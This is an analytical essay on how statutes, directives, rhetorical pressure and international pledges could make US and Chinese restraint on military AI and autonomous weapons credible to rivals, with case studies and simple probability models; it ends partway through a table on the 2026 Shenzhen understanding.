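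## Restraint written into domestic law

The nuclear reductions of 1991 rested on speeches, and a later president could have reversed them with another speech. A legislature can make a pledge harder to reverse by turning it into law. To escape a statute, an American president normally needs both chambers of Congress to repeal it, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final Senate vote.

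A pledge written into statute depends less on one leader's aims because repealing it requires other people's consent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next president will want to drop a limit on military AI. If the limit is an executive order, B faces a 30% risk that it will be dropped. If it is a statute, and there is an even chance that Congress would go along with such a president, the risk falls to 15%. In the earlier example of preventive war, B held back only if the risk of A's turning aggressive was at most about 17%, so a statute could keep the peace where an order would not. The benefit shrinks when one election gives the same party the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

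A rival also gets warning from a repeal, because Congress votes in public. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will build a banned weapon in the next few years, and a 70% chance that A would repeal the ban first if it planned to build one. If those years pass without a repeal, B should lower its estimate that A will build the weapon to 23%.

A statute can put officials at personal risk too. Congress often imposes restraint by forbidding the government to spend money on something. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly violates such a ban can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutions are practically unknown, but the law gives auditors a violation to look for and cautious officials a reason to refuse an order.

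### How governments escape their own laws

Repeal can be easier than the rules suggest, because Congress can include it as a single paragraph in the National Defense Authorization Act, the large defence bill it passes every year. Some limits expire after a year without being repealed. Congress had told the Air Force every year since fiscal 2017 to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act for fiscal 2026 moved this rule into the permanent US Code. Supporters of a yearly rule have to get it renewed each year, while a permanent rule stays in force if Congress does nothing. Because this rule sets a minimum number of weapons, Congress has used the permanent form to prevent restraint.

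Many statutes also let the government waive them in an emergency, and the officials who decide whether there is an emergency may be the ones who want the waiver.

A government can also interpret a law in secret. From 2006, American intelligence agencies collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute that let them demand items "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court accepted this interpretation. The public learned of it in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute did not allow the collection. A foreign government that read only the published text would have misjudged American practice for seven years. Government lawyers could similarly stretch the word "decision" in a law that reserved for humans the decision to launch a weapon.

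American courts might never hear the case, because they require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had watched them. If the Pentagon secretly let machines choose targets, perhaps nobody could show the necessary injury.

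Judges are most reluctant to intervene during war, when a limit on weapons matters most. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and an appeals court dismissed a suit that members of Congress had brought over the campaign. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution.

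### Anti-satellite tests, 1983 to 1988

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a missile that fighter aircraft could fire at satellites. Congress at first allowed tests against objects in space if the president certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan gave this certification in August 1985, and in September the missile destroyed an old American research satellite.

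In December 1985 Congress changed the condition, forbidding further tests against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon against such an object after 3 October 1985. Reagan could vouch for his own good faith, but he could not honestly certify a Soviet test that had not happened. The new condition also gave Moscow some control over American policy, because the ban would continue as long as the Soviet Union did not test and Congress kept renewing it.

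The Air Force kept testing in 1986 by firing the missile twice at the infrared light of stars, which the ban did not cover. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988, partly because of the limits on testing.

Moscow could infer from the law that Congress wanted to avoid a contest in space, but it already knew that Reagan did not want the ban. The law therefore gave Moscow a reason to rely on American conduct without reassuring it about the president's intentions. Congress let the ban lapse after the missile was cancelled, but Moscow could conclude little from that because there was nothing left to test.

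### Nuclear tests since 1992

On 2 October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending act that halted American nuclear tests for nine months. After that, the act allowed at most 15 more tests, mainly for safety, and prohibited underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Bush objected to these limits, but the same act funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and an election was a month away, so his signature was poor evidence of his views on testing.

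Bill Clinton, who won that election, carried out none of the 15 tests. Russia could learn more from this than from the act, since Clinton was giving up something the law allowed.

In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. This ended the American testing ban of 1992, which was to lapse if any foreign state tested after a 1996 deadline. Neither Russia nor China had tested since that deadline, so third countries had released the United States from a limit that mattered mainly to its great-power rivals. The United States still did not test in the next quarter of a century. Before 1998 a rival could not tell whether the law or American preferences explained this restraint. Afterwards the law could not be the reason, so continued restraint was better evidence of what American governments wanted. When Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis"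 with other countries, the 1992 ban no longer prohibited it.

### Low-yield warheads, 1993 to 2020

The defence act of November 1993 barred the energy department from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. A ban on research stops a programme earlier than a ban on deployment would, but outsiders can hardly check research inside a weapons laboratory. The Cold War had ended and few people in Washington were pressing for such a weapon, so the ban was easy to enact and gave a rival little information about how the United States would behave if it wanted one.

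Congress repealed the ban in November 2003 at the request of George W. Bush's administration, but still required the energy department to get specific approval before starting engineering development of a low-yield weapon. Congress removed that requirement in 2018, and by early 2020 the navy had deployed a low-yield version of a submarine warhead.

Anyone who read American statutes could see each step. The administration said it wanted the 2003 repeal so that it would be free to study new warheads, and for years it gained little more than that freedom. A rival that took the repeal as proof that the United States had decided to build one would have been wrong for more than a decade.

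### Choosing the harder legal form

A leader may reveal something about his intentions by choosing a legal form that is hard to obtain. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in 2005 that American presidents sometimes submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, when they could have made an executive agreement without one. The extra effort shows foreign governments that the president values the agreement. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modeled a similar argument for states joining an international institution, and that model can be adapted to a statute.

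Suppose a reliable government would gain 6 from lasting cooperation with B and an unreliable one would gain 2. Either would gain 10 by cheating, but a law against cheating would impose a penalty of 6, leaving 4. Under that law, the reliable government complies and the unreliable one cheats. If passing the law takes 5 in political effort, only the reliable government will pass it, so B can trust a government that does. If it takes 3, an unreliable government may pass it too, and if it takes 7, neither will.

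Martin stresses that the cost has to fall within a narrow range. For AI, there may be no such range. If cheating were worth 20 instead of 10, it would still be worth 14 after the penalty, and the previously reliable government would cheat too.

Martin reviews research that gives mixed support to the idea that formal commitments bind. Jana von Stein found that a provision of the International Monetary Fund's treaty screened out countries that would have struggled to comply but did little to constrain those that accepted it. Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment responded to investment treaties that both countries had ratified but not to those they had only signed. Military allies, who have usually gone to the trouble of making a formal treaty, break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time.

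The argument also depends on who makes the effort to get the law passed. Reagan and Bush did not work to pass the limits on anti-satellite and nuclear tests, so those laws were signals from Congress. A president who spent months persuading reluctant senators to restrict his own use of AI would himself be sending a signal.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons rests mainly on Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before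 use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The executive can also rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes how the Department of Homeland Security quietly revised its own AI directive so that one official could waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception complied with the law and government-wide policy.

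Congress has mostly used statutes to find out what happens to Directive 3000.09, not to fix its content. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

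The waiver notices must be unclassified, but nobody has to publish them, so B would depend on a committee or a journalist to do so. A waiver could also outlast its expected duration without another notice.

The act for fiscal 2025 also states that, as a matter of American policy, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Although this policy is written into statute, it carries no penalty. It also covers only how others carry out the president's decision, so it would not stop a president from relying on a machine's advice when deciding.

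Legal limits became more important in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If vendors cannot set their own limits, the law is the main outside limit on how the Pentagon uses the models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

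### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The strictest proposal with a realistic chance of passing is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence act for fiscal 2027. It would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The text would also write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, with detailed requirements for testing, human intervention and records of how weapons select targets. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is far from a general pledge of restraint.

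| Proposal | Main requirement | Main gap | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon; legal standards for autonomous weapons | Does not ban AI in nuclear targeting or address the directive's waivers | Committee approved it 18–9; full Senate has not taken it up |
| House defence bill | Pentagon must update its policy within a year | Leaves most of the content to the Pentagon | House passed it 216–212 |
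| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Senior approval and 15 days' notice to Congress before high-risk uses | Notice can come 48 hours after deployment in "extraordinary circumstances" | Introduced on 2 June; not enacted |

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) includes an exception for extraordinary circumstances and lets the defence secretary decide when they exist. The secretary must explain the reasons, but by then the system would already be in use.

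A nuclear ban would be weak evidence of general restraint. Hardly any government wants a machine to decide to start a nuclear war, so a government that planned to automate everything else could accept the ban without giving up much. The requirement to keep targeting records might help more, because investigators could examine them. But the Senate text relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as expected, and Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

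A rival can learn little from the bills' progress about support for these limits. A vote to take up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Democrats blocked it over Trump's war in Iran, and most House Democrats voted against their chamber's bill for the same reason. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the two bills as attempts by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy, so Beijing would be mistaken to read the AI provisions as an offer to China.

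Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats, who won both chambers on 3 November, would then start again. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials, which might expose breaches even without a new law.

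Bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly restrict companies. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems for federal evaluation before release. Such a law could slow a country's AI industry, but it would not by itself limit how the armed forces used the systems that passed. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that tell AI models how to behave, and adopting institutional rules that make this provision harder to remove. A statute could supply such a rule, though a rival would still struggle to confirm that the Pentagon's models followed it.

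### Law and party rule in China

A Chinese statute binds the leadership less because the leadership controls the people who would have to enforce it. The full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill the leadership put before it, and it voted 2,958 to 2 to end presidential term limits. No court can strike down a statute or overrule the Party's top leaders. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and issues its own regulations. In 2023 the legislature's standing committee authorised the commission to change how criminal procedure applies within the armed forces in wartime.

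In Martin's terms, Xi can pass a law too easily for it to separate a sincere leader from an insincere one. A law restricting military AI could still guide officials and commanders, but a rival could not treat it as a limit on Xi himself. China's best-known attempt to tie its hands by statute, the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, commits the state to force rather than restraint. It calls for "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan under certain conditions, but those conditions are vague enough to leave the leadership a choice.

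Party documents may be better evidence than statutes. A decision by the Party's Central Committee sets priorities for officials throughout the country, so reversing it openly would mean telling them all that the line had changed. The Party can also discipline a general who automates a weapon without permission. Xi has his own reason to enforce a rule that reserves decisions about force for the Central Military Commission, because he wants to keep those decisions in the Party's hands. Such a rule would therefore be fairly credible as a limit on commanders, though it would leave Xi free to change the policy.

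Budgets, command exercises and officer training could come closer to what Jervis calls indices, if foreign analysts can observe them. An internal manual that Beijing did not expect foreigners to read would be stronger evidence than one it published for them.

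## Case studies of states held to their own words

A court is unlikely to hold an American president or a Chinese leader to a promise about AI weapons, but critics can still quote a government's own principles back at it. This pressure is called rhetorical entrapment. A state first professes a norm because doing so brings some advantage, such as prestige. When the norm later becomes inconvenient, critics point out that the state's conduct contradicts its earlier statements. The state can't reject this criticism without looking insincere to people whose good opinion it needs, so it changes its policy even though its interests have not changed.

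In the audience-cost experiments, voters judged a president who had promised a specific act. Entrapment requires only that the state has endorsed a general principle from which critics can argue that an act follows. It also differs from persuasion because the state's leaders may still think the new policy is a mistake, as long as they stop saying so.

### How Eastern Europe joined the European Union

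In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union (EU) agreed to admit the former communist countries. Of the twelve members of the EU's forerunner, the European Community, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment. The applicants could not force the others to agree. Most applicants did 40% to 65% of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for at most about 5% of the members' external trade. At first, the applicants received only association agreements, which protected Western farmers, steelmakers and textile firms.

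The EC's founding treaty called on other European peoples who shared its ideals to join, and let any European state apply. During the Cold War, EC leaders could repeat such promises without having to act on them, because no communist country was going to apply. In December 1989 they declared that their objective was still "overcoming the divisions of Europe".

Eastern European governments treated that phrase as a promise of membership, though it was not one. Hungary's foreign minister recalled that the EC had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons. Margaret Thatcher said that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then run a club too exclusive to admit them. Jacques Delors, head of the EC's executive Commission, mocked governments that made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

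Sceptics of enlargement had few respectable replies. Some argued that the EC should deepen its own integration before enlarging, but Germany and the Commission wanted to do both. According to an adviser's memoirs, the French president, François Mitterrand, found it morally awkward to resist enlargement. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting the hopes of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia to join, and Hungary's prime minister promptly announced that he trusted Mitterrand's word. The turning point came at Copenhagen in June 1993, when the members agreed that the associated countries "shall become members". Negotiations with the first five of these countries opened in March 1998.

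Sceptical governments came to accept enlargement in large part through small steps. Suppose a government would lose 10 units from enlargement and 3 in standing from opposing it. If asked to admit new members at once, it refuses. If asked only to endorse their eventual membership, which it thinks has a 20% chance of happening, it expects to lose 2 and agrees. Critics can then quote its endorsement against it. If that raises the loss from a later refusal to 12, the government will admit the new members.

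The rival explanation is that enlargement served the members' interests all along. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that the existing members expected long-term economic and geopolitical gains, and that the applicants accepted poor terms because they needed the EU more than it needed them. Farmers in the countries that joined in 2004 at first received only a quarter of the usual direct payments, and existing members could restrict workers from the new ones for up to seven years. Shame may have led the members to admit these countries, even though bargaining settled the terms. Schimmelfennig noticed that the members hardly discussed the goal of accession but fought over minor trade concessions.

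His main evidence is the sceptics' silence, and he concedes that he cannot show directly what caused it. Governments that thought membership was decades away might have kept quiet without feeling shame.

### Britain and cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, and those that don't explode at first can kill civilians later. Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) studies how Britain went from resisting a ban to championing one.

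British forces had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, and in November 2006 Britain opposed negotiating a ban on them at the United Nations talks in Geneva. But its government was proud of having signed the 1997 treaty against landmines. That month the press obtained a letter in which a cabinet minister, Hilary Benn, told colleagues that it was difficult to oppose landmines so prominently and still defend cluster munitions.

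In 2007 Norway started separate talks among states that wanted a treaty, and Britain joined them. That March, Britain withdrew its "dumb" cluster munitions but kept others, chiefly an artillery shell whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Critics could then hold Britain to this distinction. In December a Norwegian charity and its research partners reported that about a tenth of such bomblets fired by Israel in Lebanon in 2006 had failed, many times the rate their supporters claimed.

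The final talks opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008, and that day a group of retired British commanders urged the government in a letter to *The Times* to give up cluster munitions. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced on 28 May that Britain would withdraw all of its cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted the treaty two days later. Petrova adds that Britain was enticed as well as trapped, since changing sides let it claim some credit for the treaty.

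Interests explain part of the change. The treaty exempts certain munitions with sensors that find individual targets, and it lets members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, such as the United States. Britain therefore gave up little of military value, much as Kennedy did when he removed obsolete missiles from Turkey. But the shell was as useful in late May as in early May, when the Ministry of Defence was still defending it, so the argument probably determined when Britain gave it up.

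### Why the audience matters

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), call a similar process rhetorical coercion. They doubt that scholars can establish what leaders believe, so they study what leaders can say. Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public that listens to both. The opponent can reject the claimant's framing of the issue, or accept it and deny that the claimant's demand follows from it. Coercion works when the opponent can find no version of either reply that the public would accept.

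One case is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men have been subject to conscription since 1956. Druze leaders argued that citizens with equal duties deserved equal rights. Israeli politicians struggled to answer because they had long linked full citizenship to military service. Most other Arab citizens did not serve, so they could not use this argument.

A state confronted with its own words can simply say no if nobody whose support it needs is listening, so critics can make little use of private assurances. The public also decides which replies are acceptable, and a public frightened of an enemy will accept replies that it would reject in peacetime.

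### States that escaped

In February 2022 the White House said that Russia's reported use of cluster munitions in Ukraine could be a war crime. In July 2023 it announced that it would send American cluster munitions to Ukraine. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) notes that 111 countries had ratified the ban on these weapons, but the United States, Ukraine and Russia had not. It also notes that the criticism was sometimes indirect. The charge of hypocrisy did Washington little harm, because allies that had banned the weapons cared more about Ukraine's defence.

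Other governments have redefined the terms of their pledges. In a 2002 memo, lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. President George W. Bush could then declare in 2003 that his country was leading the fight against torture, while the CIA was waterboarding prisoners. The government withdrew the memo after it leaked in 2004, but other memos soon approved the same methods.

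A state can also leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

American policy on landmines shows that campaigners can succeed in holding one president to a pledge and still see the next abandon it. In 1994 Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, but he refused to sign the 1997 ban. Campaigners kept quoting his aim to his successors and drew Barack Obama towards the ban, most of which he accepted in 2014 everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump cancelled this policy in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

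The table sets out what the two successful cases had in common and where each element was missing.

| What helped critics | Eastern enlargement | British cluster munitions | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state needed their good opinion | Fellow members of the EC | Parliament, voters and treaty partners | Allies put Ukraine's defence first |
| They had access and credibility | The Commission, Germany, the Czech president Václav Havel | Retired generals, a cabinet minister | Few people could see the torture memos |
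| The text was clear | Any European state could apply | Britain's own distinction between safer and "dumb" types | Lawyers could redefine "torture" |
| The conduct was visible | Refusals in open negotiations | Unexploded bomblets on the ground | The CIA's prisons were secret |
| Compliance looked affordable | Membership seemed far off | Britain had other weapons | Lithuania feared an invasion |

Two successes are not enough to show that every row is necessary, especially since scholars chose both cases because the policy changed. The rows are better read as questions to ask about a new case.

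### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in 2021 that members had reaffirmed principles from 2019 that humans must always bear responsibility for the use of these weapons. Critics can quote this text, but it is weak because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having chosen, or even seen, the target.

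Experts got closer to a usable text in 2026, when they agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have given critics something definite to compare with a country's conduct.

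In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations on rules for killer robots. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had voted for a milder resolution on the subject in 2023. It evidently expected little harm from changing sides or from voting with the other four.

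The convention's members held a review conference on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia was trying to limit the access that entrapment depends on. It also argued that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора* (2026). A state can use this argument to accept the norm while denying that anything new follows from it.

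Human rights groups wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block an agreement.

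Even the positions of the states in the middle are hard to establish. IBTimes UK, relaying the broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among those seeking a timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, relaying *The Guardian*, says both countries opposed new law and favoured a non-binding agreement. It is hard for critics to show that a government has been inconsistent if they cannot tell what its position was.

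Critics could try another forum. Campaigners got the bans on landmines and cluster munitions by moving to talks that no opponent could veto. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do so again. Such talks might produce a clear text quickly. But the United States, Russia and China opposed both earlier bans (Petrova, *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, 2019), and none of the three has joined either treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly put pressure on a country like Britain while leaving the leading military powers outside.

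### The principle of human control

Washington and Beijing both say that humans should control AI in war. RBC-Ukraine reports that at the review conference the United States cited the recent talks between Trump and Xi on the need for human control, but still opposed a binding treaty. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, it accepted the principle but denied the implication that a treaty was needed. Activists accused it of blocking stronger rules, but the accusation did not expose a contradiction because the United States had never promised to support such rules.

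From the start, China left itself room to develop autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counts China among 40 countries that wanted new international law, but China wanted it "on use only", which leaves it free to develop the weapons. A 2018 Chinese position paper described them as weapons that humans could not stop once started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could build highly autonomous drones without contradicting the paper. It abstained in the October vote, but in November it was among the states that backed a new protocol or were ready to, according to RBC-Ukraine. A French analyst quoted by The Straits Times calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

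The American and Chinese governments are also badly placed to shame each other. British ministers listened to retired British generals, but an American president would lose little at home by ignoring a Chinese spokesman, and might gain by it. Allies and American officers would have a better chance of influencing Washington. Domestic critics in China have no comparable access, so pressure would have to come mainly from abroad, perhaps from the developing countries whose support Beijing seeks at the UN. Any critics would need evidence of what the armed forces were doing. This would be harder to get than evidence of bomblets, which lie in fields for years and can be photographed, because a setting that lets software choose targets leaves nothing to photograph.

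### What a quotable text tells a rival

A state that gives its critics a clear text takes a risk only if it minds their criticism. If there are 100 equally likely versions of state A, 50 might be sincere, 25 might mean to cheat but value their standing, and 25 might mean to cheat and be able to ignore criticism. All 100 will endorse a vague principle of human control, so state B's confidence that A is sincere stays at 50%. If the promise is instead that a named officer will check every target, and others could discover a breach, the cheats who value their standing will not make the promise. The other 75 will, and 50 of the 75 are sincere, so B's confidence should rise to 67% when A makes it. If B already knows that A ignores criticism, the clear text should not change B's mind.

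A clear text can also deter honest governments from making the promise. Some may want machines to shoot down incoming missiles faster than any officer could check them, and others may fear that hostile lawyers will stretch the words. If half of the honest states refuse for such reasons, 25 honest states and 25 shameless ones make the promise, and B is back at 50%. Washington's opposition to a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it plans to remove humans from targeting. Its part in deleting the sentence about the human check is somewhat stronger evidence, because a government that expected the sentence to have no effect could have left it in.

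B should also ask when the text would start to constrain policy. The EC's members endorsed a united Europe when they had to give up nothing to do so. An observer in 1980 would have been wrong to infer that they wanted Poland as a member, but the endorsement helped Poland join in 2004. A vague American or Chinese endorsement of human control might likewise reveal little about either government's present intentions and yet constrain a successor, if critics whose opinion matters keep quoting it and can see what the armed forces do.

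## The AI restraint pledges of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments have made several public promises about military AI. Five questions help to show what a rival could learn from each of them:

- Would an insincere state have made the same promise?
- Who heard it?
- Who could detect a breach?
- Who would punish one?
- Did the rival change its behaviour or its stated beliefs?

| Pledge | Content | Who took part | Form |
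|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight, a way to switch off faulty systems | The United States and nearly 60 other states by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia | Published, not legally binding |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | A similar sentence in each government's summary |
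| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 of the 85 states attending, but not the United States or China | Published, not legally binding |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Trump and Xi, by the American account | No shared text |

### Two published declarations

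The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Its measures largely follow rules the Pentagon already had. Many rely on words such as "appropriate", so each government judges its own compliance. None of the measures forbids letting machines choose targets, so an army that planned to do this could have endorsed them all.

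The February draft also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. A suspicious rival might conclude that Washington wanted more freedom. But the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy, and most of the countries it hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, so the sentence may have seemed out of place.

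China did not endorse the declaration, though it had supported a milder "call to action" at the same conference. China may have objected more to American authorship than to the content. The endorsers were mainly America's allies and partners, who could in principle punish the United States by cooperating less. But the declaration provided for no inspectors or complaints procedure, and most of what it covers happens inside defence ministries.

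The 2023 declaration proved a poor guide to American policy after the government in Washington changed. In February 2026 the Spanish city of A Coruña hosted the third conference on "responsible AI in the military domain" (REAIM), a series that began in The Hague. Thirty-five states signed its principles, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, whereas about 60 had backed the main document at each of the two earlier conferences. The United States declined to sign, although the principles were close to those it had promoted three years before. Its refusal did not breach the declaration, so allies had no definite violation to punish.

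Signing would have had so few consequences that a rival could learn more from a refusal than from a signature. If 70% of governments that intend to automate targeting would refuse to sign, and 50% of the others would refuse because they dislike international rules or want to bargain later, a refusal should raise a rival's estimate of the chance that a government intends to automate from 50% to 58%. Washington and Beijing both refused, so each gave the other a mild reason for suspicion.

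Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said at the conference that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to handicap themselves against adversaries. A government that would accept limits if its adversaries did too is in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and a believable promise could help. The 35 signatures could not provide such a promise because the two largest military powers did not sign.

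### Biden and Xi on nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed each other directly when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), so neither leader could later claim that the other had invented the promise.

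As with the Senate's proposed ban on nuclear launch decisions by AI, nearly any leader could have agreed to the sentence, whatever he planned for the rest of his forces. Yet China took six months to agree. The United States, Britain and France had all made similar commitments in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to follow. China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, as BusinessLIVE notes, and may have feared that one agreed sentence would lead to demands for more. That fear would explain the delay, but China would have had it whether or not it was sincere, so Washington could not judge China's sincerity from the delay.

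The Lima statement is also narrower than the American commitment of 2022, which covers the actions that inform and carry out a president's decision as well as the decision itself. If an automated warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader approved its recommended counterattack within minutes, that leader's government would not have broken the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

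Nobody outside either country's nuclear command could easily detect a breach, and American voters could not punish Biden for one because he left office nine weeks later.

There is no clear sign that the statement changed either side's policy. BusinessLIVE reported at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Before the meeting, the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, and its 2025 assessment still projected 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. But the number of warheads has little bearing on who would decide to launch them, so Washington could have believed Xi completely without changing its forecast.

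### What each government said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account relayed by Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The account does not mention military decisions.

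Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) records. Foreign minister Wang Yi used the phrase again with two American visitors on 23 October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Repeating a stock phrase gives a rival no new evidence, even if the government repeating it is sincere.

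Trump's public position changed during the trip. At the summit he rejected global regulation of AI. He then told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). On 20 November, back in Washington, he told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

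The specific claim about military decisions came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who appeared on CNBC the same day. He described the understanding in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

| Bessent's words | What an army could still do |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Use AI for advice, with a person taking part in every decision |
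| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Let machines act alone in anything it calls minor |
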